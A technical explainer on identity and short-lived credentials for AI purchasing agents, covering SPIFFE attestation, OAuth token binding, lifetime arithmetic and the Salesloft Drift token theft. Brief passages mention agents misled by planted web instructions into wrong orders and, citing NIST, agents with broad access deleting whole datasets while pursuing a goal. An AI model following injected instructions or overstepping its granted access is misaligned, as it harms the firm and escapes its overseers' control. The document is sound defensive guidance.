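An authorization server that issues one-hour tokens has to verify the agent's identity each time it issues one. If the agent identifies itself with a password in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can request tokens too, so the one-hour lifetime provides very little protection.

SPIFFE removes the stored password by having the platform confirm which program is running, a process called attestation. SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard, does this in roughly six steps:

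1. An operator registers a rule, for example that a program running from a certain software image under a certain system account is the purchasing agent.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the purchasing agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. It does not present a password.
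4. The helper asks the operating system and the platform which program made the request, and compares the answer with the registered rules.
5. If they match, the helper creates a new pair of keys, and the server signs an identity document called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). This links the public key to the agent's identifier, such as spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent.
6. Before the SVID expires, the helper obtains a replacement with a new key.

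These steps produce an X.509-SVID, a certificate similar to the ones websites use. To use it, the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key. The other common type, the JWT-SVID, is a signed token that works for anyone who has a copy. SPIRE's default lifetimes have long been one hour for X.509-SVIDs and five minutes for JWT-SVIDs, and operators can change both. The shorter default suits JWT-SVIDs because they are easier to steal and use.

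An SVID identifies the agent but does not contain its spending limit. The supplier could use the identifier to look up the agent's limit, such as $500 per order, in its own policy. It is more convenient for the firm to put the limit in an access token, which the agent can get by using its SVID to prove its identity to the authorization server in step 4 of the OAuth process. The SVID then replaces the long-lived secret that Kasselman and colleagues want to eliminate.

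With this arrangement, the two lifetimes are added together. Suppose a thief copies a one-hour SVID and its private key just after the SVID is issued at 9:00, and the authorization server will issue a one-hour access token to anyone who can use them. The thief can request a last token just before 10:00 and use it until almost 11:00, so the exposure window is nearly two hours.

Attestation shows that the expected program is running, but the program may still behave badly. An agent misled by planted instructions passes every check and receives its next SVID on time.

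Someone could also replace the agent's model without changing the rest of the program. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this as a threat and recommends a signed record of the approved code and model, which the platform compares with what is running. This is feasible if the firm runs the model itself. If the agent calls a model on another company's servers, the firm largely has to trust that company about which model is running.

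The firm must also decide how many agents share an identity. If ten copies of the purchasing agent use one identifier, the supplier cannot tell from its records which copy placed a fraudulent order, and blocking that identifier stops all ten. The coalition recommends a separate identity for each running copy. This takes little work with SPIFFE, because software creates and replaces the credentials.

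### Tying a token to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that agents carry these tokens across many networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. A key-bound token, such as an AP2 mandate, works only with the agent's private key, which the agent never sends.

Binding can use mutual TLS, a version of the web's usual encryption in which both sides present certificates when they connect. The agent can present its X.509-SVID as its certificate. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of that certificate into the access token, and the supplier checks that the fingerprint matches the certificate on the connection.

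DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works without a certificate. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent signs a short proof that contains the time, the request's address and type, a unique number and a hash of the token. The supplier checks the signature and rejects proofs that are too old. It can also store the unique numbers for a short time so nobody can use the same proof twice.

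Binding a token to a key makes the token useless to a thief who doesn't also have the key, from the moment it is stolen. With a five-minute bearer token, which isn't bound to a key, a thief placing one $500 order a minute could cost the firm $2,500, and an automated thief could place orders much faster.

A thief who breaks into the agent's machine may well get both the token and the key. Storing the key in a security chip prevents the thief from copying it, but the thief can still use the chip to sign requests while in control of the machine. Short token lifetimes help once the thief loses that access, because the last token soon expires and the thief cannot use the key to get another. A firm that can afford both the chip and short lifetimes should therefore use them together.

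Mutual TLS can also shorten the two-hour exposure window in the SVID example. If the token is tied to the stolen certificate and the supplier rejects expired certificates, the token stops working when the certificate expires at 10:00. A minor drawback is that the agent needs a new access token whenever it replaces its certificate.

Each method has weaknesses. Many companies place a proxy or gateway in front of their services, and the agent's encrypted connection often ends there. The ordering system behind it then cannot check the agent's certificate unless the gateway passes on the details. DPoP proofs can pass through the gateway intact, but they do not cover the contents of a request, so someone who controls the gateway could change an order from one printer to five. Kasselman and colleagues describe another option, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the agent also signs a hash of the contents.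 This seems worth the extra work for orders and payments.

Agents need one more protection that ordinary software does not. An AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that carries out the model's requests. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any credentials. If the model requests 20 boxes of paper, the surrounding program attaches the token when it sends the order. Instructions planted on a web page then cannot make the model reveal a token it has never seen, although they can still make it order the wrong thing.

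### Common failures

NIST compiled its list of bad practices from public comments and discussions with people who work on agents. The list is good evidence that practitioners recognise these problems, but it doesn't measure how common each one is.

The first is the static API key, a fixed string that a service gives a customer to include with every request. It usually doesn't expire soon, works for anyone who copies it and often gives access to everything the service offers. Kasselman and colleagues consider such keys unsuitable for agents. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts them for simple, low-risk tasks if the firm restricts their permissions and replaces them often. Neither group would allow one for an agent that spends money.

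Some suppliers may offer only long-lived API keys. The firm could then keep the supplier's key in a gateway. The gateway accepts a short-lived token from the agent, checks the order against the limits, and adds the key before sending the order on. The long-lived key still exists, but it is in one well-guarded place and the agent never handles it.

The second failure is letting an agent use a person's login. Suppose a clerk gives the purchasing agent their password for the supplier's website. The supplier's records then show the clerk placing every order, and the agent can do anything the clerk can, including ordering above $500. To stop the agent, the firm has to change the clerk's password. Running an agent under a developer's own account on a laptop creates similar problems. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where they can reach only what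 they need.

Shared logins will be hardest to eliminate among consumers. A company can require its staff to register their agents, but an online shop has little control over how its customers' agents log in and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. NIST says people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring ways to give agents their own login credentials tied to a user, but this work is at an early stage.

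The third failure is issuing short-lived tokens with broad permissions, which can look like good practice. A firm might replace a permanent API key with five-minute tokens but leave out the order limit. A single $50,000 order takes about a second, so the short lifetime does little to prevent it. NIST adds that agents given broad access may use tools or data nobody expected, and may delete entire datasets while pursuing a goal.

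### How settled the official guidance is

The NIST post, the coalition's paper and the IETF draft all recommend giving an agent its own identity, separate from that of the person it works for, and credentials that expire quickly and cover only what the task requires. They also advise firms to build on OAuth and SPIFFE instead of inventing something new for agents. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from inside the group that wrote the IETF draft, argues that the necessary standards already exist but still need to be put together.

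That is true of the basic parts, but several of the parts a firm needs for dealing with outside suppliers were still unfinished when Kasselman and colleagues published the latest version of their draft on 6 July 2026:

| Task | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Obtaining consent and issuing access tokens (OAuth 2.0) | Published in 2012 |
| Exchanging a token for a narrower one | Published in 2020 |
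| Tying a token to a certificate with mutual TLS | Published in 2020 |
| Standard fields for JWT access tokens | Published in 2021 |
| Using an SVID to log in to an authorization server | Draft |
| Obtaining a token from another organisation's server | Draft |
| Limiting a token to one transaction | Draft |

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains several related standards, was more cautious than IDPro. A group of its members told NIST in March that the identity systems agents depend on were "still maturing" in their use and deployment.

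WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of running programs, has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the subject, and the text can still change a good deal before it becomes an official IETF document.

NIST's plans are at an even earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. It lists OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidates, but most of the paper is questions for the public, such as how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In September, NIST announced final guidelines on protecting tokens, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management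 Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts on agents.

The February proposal covers agents inside a company and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The firm sees its purchasing agent as an internal system, but a supplier that has never dealt with the firm sees an unknown program asking to place orders. A firm can therefore follow established standards when it issues credentials for its own systems, but it will probably have to negotiate the details with each supplier.

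Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and add that automatic replacement removes the risk of downtime when credentials expire. The second claim is too strong, because the agent stops working if the SPIRE server or the authorization server is down for longer than the current credential lasts. Their draft also requires a service that learns of a revocation to stop accepting the affected tokens, even those that have not yet expired, so it does not rely entirely on expiry.

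## Choosing how long a credential lasts

Advice on agent identity nearly always recommends short-lived credentials, but "short" can mean five minutes or a day. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but the issuer has to produce more credentials and has less time to recover from a fault before the agent stops working. A few formulas describe these effects well enough to compare lifetimes.

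### How long a stolen credential stays usable

Let T be the credential's lifetime and r the fraction of it that passes before the agent renews. An agent that renews its one-hour credentials after 40 minutes has T = 1 hour and r = 2/3. After each renewal, it stops using the old credential, which remains valid for another 20 minutes.

Suppose a thief copies the agent's current credential at a random moment and then loses access to the agent's machine. The credential's age at that moment lies between zero and rT, with an average of rT/2. The thief therefore has T − rT/2 left on average, which equals T(1 − r/2). For the one-hour credential, that is 40 minutes. The thief has the full hour if the theft comes just after issue, and 20 minutes if it comes just before renewal. (The half-hour average given earlier assumed that the agent used each credential until it expired, so that r = 1.)

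Revocation may end the window before the credential expires. Let D be the time the firm takes to detect the theft, and P the time the revocation then takes to reach the relying parties. The window lasts for the credential's remaining life or D + P, whichever is shorter. The table assumes that D is six hours, P is ten minutes, and r = 2/3.

| Lifetime (T) | Longest window | Average window | Average window with revocation |
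|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours | 6 h 10 min |

Revocation makes no difference to the three shorter lifetimes, because the stolen credential has already expired when the news arrives. Once T is below D + P, revoking a credential that a thief has copied achieves nothing. Just above that point it achieves little. With an eight-hour credential, revocation would help in about a third of thefts and shorten the average window by 19 minutes, from 5 hours 20 minutes. (For lifetimes between 6 hours 10 minutes and 18.5 hours, the average saving is (T − W)²/(2rT), where W = D + P.)

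If software noticed the theft within a minute, D + P would be 11 minutes, and revocation would cut the average window for a one-hour credential from 40 minutes to 11. It still wouldn't help with a five-minute credential, because revocation takes ten minutes to arrive even if the firm reacts immediately.

A lifetime below D + P is not necessarily safe. If the firm took three weeks to notice a theft, a stolen two-week credential would expire before the firm could revoke it, but the thief could have used it for up to two weeks, which is far too long. Slow detection is a reason to choose a shorter lifetime.

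The calculation changes if the thief can renew the credential. An OAuth authorization server often issues an access token along with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent uses only to obtain new access tokens. A thief with the refresh token can keep renewing until the firm notices, and so can an agent that has started buying printers from a fraudulent supplier. The firm then has to stop renewal at the issuer. This can take effect immediately, because only the issuer accepts refresh tokens, but the last access token may still work for up to T.

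If access tokens last 15 minutes and detection takes six hours, the total window is at most 6 hours 15 minutes. Revoking the last access token as well would shorten the window by only five minutes, compared with almost a day if tokens last 24 hours. A firm that cannot send revocations quickly to its suppliers should therefore choose a token lifetime no longer than it is willing to wait for the agent to stop.

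### What a shorter lifetime costs

An agent that works around the clock renews every rT seconds, so it needs 86,400/(rT) credentials a day. If the issuer fails just as a renewal is due, the agent can keep working for another (1 − r)T seconds. The table again uses r = 2/3. Its third column applies if the purchasing agent needs a separate token for each of 20 suppliers.

| Lifetime (T) | Credentials per day | With 20 suppliers | Issuer outage the agent can survive |
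|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 432 | 8,640 | 1 min 40 s |
| 15 minutes | 144 | 2,880 | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 36 | 720 | 20 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1.5 | 30 | 8 hours |

These numbers are small for one agent. A company with 1,000 such agents would need 100 new tokens a second with five-minute tokens, or about eight a second with one-hour tokens. The agents could reduce the load by requesting a token only when they have an order to place, but they would then have no spare token if the issuer was down.

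The outage column probably sets the tighter limit. Few firms can count on repairing a failed server in 100 seconds, so an issuer of five-minute credentials needs a backup that takes over automatically.

If an agent has to keep working through a 30-minute outage of the service that issues its credentials, a thief who steals its current credential can use it for at least 30 minutes. The firm can reduce the average time by shortening the credential's life and renewing it more often. A 90-minute credential renewed after 60 minutes and a 45-minute credential renewed after 15 minutes both have 30 minutes left at renewal. A thief could use the first for 60 minutes on average and the second for 37.5, but with the second the agent needs 96 credentials a day instead of 24.

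### How much a thief could spend

Suppose a thief's software places a $500 order every two seconds. With a 15-minute token, it could place 450 orders, worth $225,000. A five-minute token would limit the loss to $75,000, and a one-hour token would allow $900,000. These are the maximum losses, and the averages are a third lower if r = 2/3. The firm might also recover some of the money by cancelling orders before the supplier ships them.

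A daily spending cap can limit the loss much more. If the firm caps the agent's spending at $5,000 a day, the thief reaches the cap with the tenth order, after about 20 seconds. Expiry alone would give the same protection only if the token lasted just 20 seconds. The agent would then need 6,480 tokens a day for each supplier, and a seven-second fault at the issuer could stop it.

The cap also limits losses when nobody has stolen the credential. In the earlier example of the 40 fraudulent printer orders, it would stop the agent after ten orders, for a total of $4,990 instead of $19,960.

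A gateway that handles all the firm's orders could keep the running total. If each of the 20 suppliers enforced its own $5,000 cap instead, a thief with tokens for all of them could spend $100,000. A thief who uses up the cap also blocks the agent's legitimate orders for the rest of the day, although the blocked orders should alert the firm.

The cap resets every day, so the credential's lifetime still matters. With a credential that works for three weeks, a thief could spend $105,000 without exceeding the cap. A 15-minute token reduces that to $5,000, or $10,000 if the 15 minutes span midnight. A firm should have both controls, but if its tokens already last an hour or less, it will usually gain more from adding a cap than from shortening them further.

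A spending cap doesn't protect the data a token can read. A thief could copy a customer list in seconds, well before a five-minute token expired. Restricting which records the token can read, and how many, protects the data better.

### How quickly thieves act

Very short lifetimes would be especially useful if thieves were slow to start. Suppose a thief needs ten minutes to work out how to use a stolen token. A 15-minute token that the agent renews after ten minutes has between five and 15 minutes left when the thief copies it. Half the time it expires before the thief is ready, and the average usable time falls from ten minutes to 75 seconds. The same delay would reduce the average for a one-hour token only from 40 minutes to 30.

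Recent incidents are better evidence of how much thefts cost and how long they take to detect than of this delay. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, put the amount at $600,000 and reported that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the credits, which may be one reason the theft went unnoticed for so long.

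In that case D was hundreds of hours, not six. If the attackers used the credit evenly over three weeks, they spent about $1,200 an hour. At that rate, a one-hour key that the attackers could not renew would have limited the loss to about $1,200.

Some thefts are much faster. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident response firm Mandiant, describes attackers who run AI models on their victims' accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. A loss of $100,000 a day averages about $4,200 an hour, or just over $1,000 in 15 minutes. These cases come from incident response work, so they are probably worse than average. Their hourly rate is still less than a hundredth of the $900,000 in the purchasing example, so that example is better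 treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group also found underground markets for credentials of this kind. A credential that expires within an hour should be hard to resell because a sale takes time, but the thief could still use it.

None of these figures shows how soon misuse began after the theft, or how well a thief can exploit a credential that lasts only minutes. It is safer to assume misuse starts immediately. The attackers in Microsoft's account of the ARTEX hacking framework already used software both to find secrets and to exploit them, so they had little reason to wait.

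### Where the formulas fail

The formulas apply to a thief who copies one credential and leaves. An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can copy each new credential as it arrives, so the exposure window is the length of the intrusion plus the remaining life of the last credential. If the intruder stays for three days, switching from one-hour to five-minute credentials reduces the maximum window from 73 hours to 72 hours and 5 minutes.

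In *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, an article for the professional association IDPro, Flanagan (2024) argues that replacing tokens frequently forces attackers to keep stealing new ones, which makes the attackers easier to detect. This is plausible if the attacker has to intercept each new token on a network. It is less convincing for malware on the agent's own machine, which can repeat the theft automatically.

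A thief may also turn a short-lived credential into a longer-lived one. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a security test by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in which the testers converted a stolen refresh token into a new application credential. The new credential still worked after the initial response, which had focused on the user's account. Similarly, an online service may keep a login session open after the token that started it has expired. The formulas hold only if the token cannot be used to create other credentials and the service ends access when the token expires.

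The value of P can be misleading for similar reasons. The issuer's console may show a successful revocation while a supplier is still accepting the token. Wes recommends measuring from the revocation command until the last important system denies access. The firm could test this by revoking a trial credential and recording how long each supplier keeps accepting it. If it relies on the issuer's figure, it may estimate P at a few seconds when the true value is hours.

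Differences between clocks matter more as lifetimes get shorter. A supplier whose clock is two minutes slow will accept a five-minute token for seven minutes. If the clock is two minutes fast, the supplier will reject the token after three minutes. An agent that renews after two-thirds of the token's lifetime (r = 2/3) renews at 3 minutes 20 seconds, so the supplier would refuse its orders for the last 20 seconds of every cycle. The same error would not interrupt an agent with one-hour tokens, because it renews 20 minutes before they expire. Suppliers can allow for small differences by accepting tokens slightly past their expiry, but this also gives a thief more time to use a stolen token.

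Thefts may not happen at random points in a token's lifetime. Someone who finds a token in an old backup will usually find that it has expired, while malware that captures each new token as it is issued gets nearly the full lifetime. A firm planning for the worst case should therefore use the full lifetime, T, instead of the average time remaining.

### Recommended lifetimes

US government guidance recommends that access tokens be valid for no more than one hour, and services must reject expired ones (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*). Compliance is voluntary. NIST published the final version of this guidance on protecting tokens, IR 8587, on 15 September 2026. It applies to the signed tokens that AI agents use, but excludes the wider risks of agents' access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines.

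The December 2025 draft contained the same one-hour limit and gave some of the reasoning. Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that a single threshold was very hard to pin down because systems have different protections available. They wanted shorter lifetimes for riskier resources and asked cloud providers to let customers adjust the setting. They listed four kinds of protection that could justify a different lifetime:

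- the ability to revoke a token
- software that detects suspicious use
- registration of the devices or network addresses that may use the token
- binding the token to a key

According to the draft, revocation is effective only when combined with detection. This fits the formula, since a short P helps little when D is long.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledged that immediate, universal revocation is not always possible when relying parties check tokens on their own. One login can lead to many access tokens, and revoking all of them may be technically impossible. They recommended combining short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens, because the issuer can then stop issuing new tokens without having to make every existing one revocable. They still wanted issuers to offer revocation where possible and to tell customers how far it extends. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook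 to stop token theft and forgery*, confirms that the final version also covers lifetimes and revocation.

The draft is stricter about refresh tokens for software than about access tokens. It recommends that refresh tokens have compromise detection and device registration, plus revocation and key binding where possible. For high-risk applications, it suggests considering single-use access tokens. These would limit the thief in the purchasing example to one $500 order, but the agent would need a new token for every purchase.

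In both of the attacks that prompted the guidance, the attackers forged tokens or similar signed statements, as Mascellino recounts. One group used a stolen signing key to take more than 60,000 emails from a single government agency. Someone with the signing key can set any expiry date, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped these attacks. The final guidance separately recommends that issuers replace signing keys at least every 90 days for high-impact systems and within a year for others. The one-hour limit is sensible, but it rests more on expert judgement than on evidence from these attacks.

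*Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione et al., 2025) gives more detailed figures. Hardt and colleagues wrote it for AARC, a community that develops common access rules for research infrastructures, after consulting the community's users and security specialists and comparing commercial services.

| Type of token | Default | Minimum | Maximum | Reason for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
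| Access token that the relying party checks alone | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 6 hours | Typical incident response time |
| Access token that the relying party must check with the issuer | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 25 hours | The issuer can revoke it, and users can run a short job or check the previous day's results |
| Refresh token | 30 days | 24 hours | 400 days | The owner should show that they are still involved |

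The six-hour maximum follows the same logic as comparing T with D + P. If the relying party won't learn of a revocation, the token should expire by the time the organisation could have responded. But METR's theft went unnoticed for weeks, so six hours may be optimistic for an organisation that doesn't watch its agents closely.

Some of the other reasons apply less well to agents. Hardt and colleagues chose one hour as the default partly because it gives a person time to log in and reach a service, and the 15-minute minimum matches typical session lengths. An agent can log in and reach a service in seconds. They describe the 30-day default for refresh tokens as roughly the geometric mean of a day and a year, but that mean is about 19 days. Many agents do automated work that passes through several steps with the user present only at the start, and Hardt and colleagues exclude such work unless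 ordinary refresh tokens can handle it.

Flanagan leaves each organisation to define "short" according to its tolerance for risk. She sees a case for long-lived tokens in background jobs that an expired token might interrupt, but notes that programs with SPIFFE identities do not need them. She also expects longer lifetimes to become acceptable as services become able to withdraw access in real time when something suspicious happens. Such services reduce D + P in the formula to minutes or seconds, so revocation can protect even a long-lived token. This works only if suppliers receive the warnings and act on them.

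### A starting point for the purchasing agent

For the purchasing agent, 15-minute access tokens are a reasonable first choice. They are well within the one-hour limit, and if the firm stops renewing them, every supplier will stop accepting the agent's orders within about 15 minutes, even if nobody contacts the suppliers. The refresh token should expire no later than the 30-day grant.

An agent that renews a 15-minute token every ten minutes needs an issuer that can recover from most faults within five minutes. If the issuer can't, the agent could renew every five minutes, which would give the issuer ten minutes to recover but raise the number of tokens per supplier from 144 a day to 288. If ten minutes is still too little, the firm could use one-hour tokens and tie them to the agent's key.

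In the worst case, a thief could still spend $225,000 in 15 minutes. Cutting the token lifetime to five minutes would leave $75,000 at risk and require a much more reliable issuer, so the firm should set a daily spending cap first.

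## Renewing credentials while the agent works

A purchasing agent that renews a 15-minute token every ten minutes uses 52,560 tokens in a year. If nobody reconsiders the agent's access during that time, the firm has in effect granted it access for a year. The token's lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but the renewal rules determine how long the agent keeps its authority.

Rules on when refresh tokens expire are often loose. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, notes that the OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding rule and describes the tokens only as "typically long-lasting".

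### How a refresh token works

When the manager approves the agent, the authorization server can return a refresh token along with the first access token. Renewal then works as follows:

1. Shortly before the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
2. The server checks that the refresh token is still valid and belongs to this agent.
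3. The server returns a new access token.
4. If the server uses rotation, it also returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one.

Rotation lets the server detect a stolen refresh token. Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's refresh token at 9:05 and uses it at 9:06. The thief receives the replacement, and the agent is left with a cancelled token. When the agent tries to renew at 9:10, the server detects that the token has already been used. The server records which refresh tokens belong to the same grant, so it can revoke the thief's replacement as well. An access token that the thief obtained just before 9:10 would still work until almost 9:25.

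If the agent renews before the thief, the thief presents the cancelled token instead. According to the OAuth security guidance the IETF published in 2025, the server cannot tell which of the two is the thief. It revokes the active refresh token either way, and the agent has to obtain a new approval.

Refresh token rotation detects a theft only if both the agent and the thief try to renew. If the firm has switched the agent off without revoking its refresh token, a thief can keep renewing, because the agent will never present the old copy and reveal the theft. Rotation therefore works worst for abandoned agents, which people are also least likely to be watching.

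For apps that cannot keep a secret, such as phone apps, the IETF requires refresh tokens to be either rotated or bound to a key. A key-bound token is preferable for an agent on the firm's servers.

### The refresh token as a long-lived secret

Refresh tokens let access tokens expire quickly, but a refresh token can itself be the kind of long-lived secret that short-lived tokens were meant to remove. The IETF calls refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent all the access the principal has granted the app. The purchasing agent's refresh token could produce access tokens for all 20 suppliers, even if a given access token works at only one.

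Some widely used services have let refresh tokens last indefinitely. Companies keep customer records in Salesforce's software, and many other products connect to it through OAuth. An older version of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* gives "valid until revoked" as the default for a refresh token, though administrators could instead make the token expire after a fixed time or after a period without use. According to Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, neither the refresh token nor the access token for the company's command-line tool expires by default. The document advises administrators to make the refresh token expire after 90 days or less and the access token after 15 minutes.

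Online services are gradually tightening these defaults. Shopify, which runs online shops, has required expiring tokens for new public apps since 1 April 2026, but exempts older public apps and all custom apps. A firm that builds an agent for its own shop would probably register it as a custom app, so the agent could still hold a token that never expires.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from an AI chat agent to copy data from hundreds of companies. The agent, Drift, answers visitors on its customers' websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to the customers' accounts at Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

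Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its statements, traces the theft to an intruder who had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

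*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the investigation by Google and Mandiant. The attackers used the Salesforce tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They exported large volumes of records and searched them for more credentials, including passwords and cloud access keys. On 9 August they also used tokens from a separate connection, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

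Drift held several kinds of credentials, and the companies had to cancel them in different ways:

- On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection.
- Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after its investigation confirmed on 28 August that attackers had used them. By then 19 days had passed since the misuse.
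- Salesloft replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens.
- Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft could not revoke these, so it told the customers to do it themselves at each service.

Larsen and colleagues do not say when the stolen tokens were due to expire. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, says that many were months old when the attackers used them. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim is consistent with tokens working by default until someone revokes them.

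### What shorter access tokens would have changed

Cloudflare was one of the victims and published a timeline of the attack (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August. They returned on 13, 14 and 16 August to find out what the account held and how much data they could request at a time. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds. The text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, and Cloudflare replaced them all. Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until 23 August, three days after Salesloft cut the connection.

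If the access tokens had lasted 15 minutes, an attacker who had stolen only an access token could have made the first visit but would have needed a new token for each later visit. This limit would have prevented several days of preparation with one stolen token, but not the export, which took less than a quarter of the token's lifetime.

With a refresh token, the attackers could have obtained a new access token for every visit, and the 15-minute limit would have changed very little. An app running on a server normally has to present its own secret along with the refresh token, but the attackers had copied secrets from Salesloft's systems, so this requirement may not have hindered them much.

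Rotation would probably have helped more. Drift was still in service, so both Drift and the attackers would have needed to renew, and the server would have noticed the reused token. The attackers might then have stolen the replacement if they still had access to Drift's systems.

Checking where the renewal request came from might also have worked. According to Clari/Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses. The attackers connected from elsewhere, including through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. But they had been inside Drift's cloud systems, so they could perhaps have sent their requests from there.

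Kolhe treats the theft as a case of authority that remained after its purpose had ended. That may be right for customers who had forgotten about Drift. But Cloudflare was still using Drift to let website visitors contact it, so an issuer that checked only whether the task was still open would have renewed the stolen token.

### What an issuer can check at renewal

Each renewal gives the issuer a chance to refuse. Besides checking the refresh token, it could ask four questions about the grant and the agent:

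| Question | How the issuer could answer it | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task still open? | Ask the system that tracks the firm's tasks | An agent left running after its work is finished |
| Has the grant reached its end date? | Compare the stored date with the clock | Renewal after day 30 |
| Has the agent's software changed? | Require a fresh SVID that matches the approved software | A replaced program |
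| Does the principal still consent? | Look for a withdrawal, and confirm that someone is still responsible for the agent | An agent whose manager has left |

In Kolhe's example, an agent's task ends on day 10, the employee responsible for it leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45 with a token valid for 90 days. A check on the task would have stopped renewal on day 10. If the firm had no record of when tasks end, a check on the employee would still have stopped it on day 30.

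The end date is the easiest of the four to enforce, because the issuer already has it. In a draft for the IETF, Watson of Google proposes that servers track separately how long the principal's permission lasts and how long an app may hold a refresh token without using it. Suppose a user grants access for ten days and the server requires renewal at least every seven. An app that renews on day 2 has another seven days to use its new refresh token. If it renews on day 7, it has only three, because the permission ends on day 10. If it first tries to renew on day 8, the server refuses.

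Access tokens would also have to expire no later than the permission itself. If the purchasing agent renewed its token five minutes before its 30-day grant ended, the new token would last five minutes instead of 15.

Checking the software is less reliable. A fresh SVID shows that the program matches the operator's rules, so it reveals a software change only if those rules specify the approved version. It doesn't reveal new instructions in the agent's prompt. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes proposed standards that would confirm an agent's security when it starts. An agent that runs for weeks would need the same check again at renewal.

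Most systems check only that nobody has withdrawn consent. Kalyanasundaram recommends periodic recertification, in which the firm confirms that the agent still needs its access and still has an owner. When the firm retires an agent, it should also cancel the access of any agents to which the retired agent delegated work.

Deployed systems mostly check the token instead of the reasons for the grant. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave partners with apps used by more than two customers until 11 May 2026, nine months after the Drift theft, to use rotation and limit renewal to a list of at most 256 network addresses. A refresh token also expires after 30 days without use. Docusign (2026), which makes document-signing software, was still introducing these controls in August, so not every large partner met the deadline.

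These requirements would make a repeat of the Drift theft harder, but none of them checks whether the customer still wants the connection. The 30-day limit comes closest because it should end connections that everyone has abandoned, but it restarts whenever the app renews, and an app can renew without doing any useful work. Nintex, whose software automates office tasks, advises customers to schedule a job that contacts Salesforce about every 25 days to keep the token from expiring. That job would run about 15 times a year and keep the connection alive indefinitely without anyone deciding whether it should continue.

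Nintex's advice is reasonable because a task that runs once a quarter would otherwise fail. But it means the issuer can no longer use activity as evidence that anyone needs the connection. A fixed end date avoids this problem because the agent cannot postpone it.

### Agents that work when nobody is present

Many agents run for days or wait for something to happen. The purchasing agent might do nothing for six weeks and then order paper at 3 a.m. because stock is low. It needs authority at that moment, even though the manager who approved the agent is asleep.

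Kalyanasundaram describes a token vault for such cases, a separate service that keeps the refresh token and uses it to get a new access token with narrow permissions when the agent needs to act. The agent receives only the access token, so it cannot leak the refresh token, but the vault becomes a valuable target. Attackers used Drift's store of tokens to get into hundreds of companies at once. A firm that uses an outside vault should therefore ask whether the refresh tokens are bound to keys and whether those keys are kept apart from the tokens.

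The firm could also avoid refresh tokens. The authorization server would store the 30-day grant and check it each time the agent identified itself with its SVID to request an access token. A long wait would cause no trouble, since there would be no refresh token to expire from lack of use. This seems the best arrangement for an agent that acts under its own permissions, provided the firm runs the authorization server or can agree on the method with whoever does.

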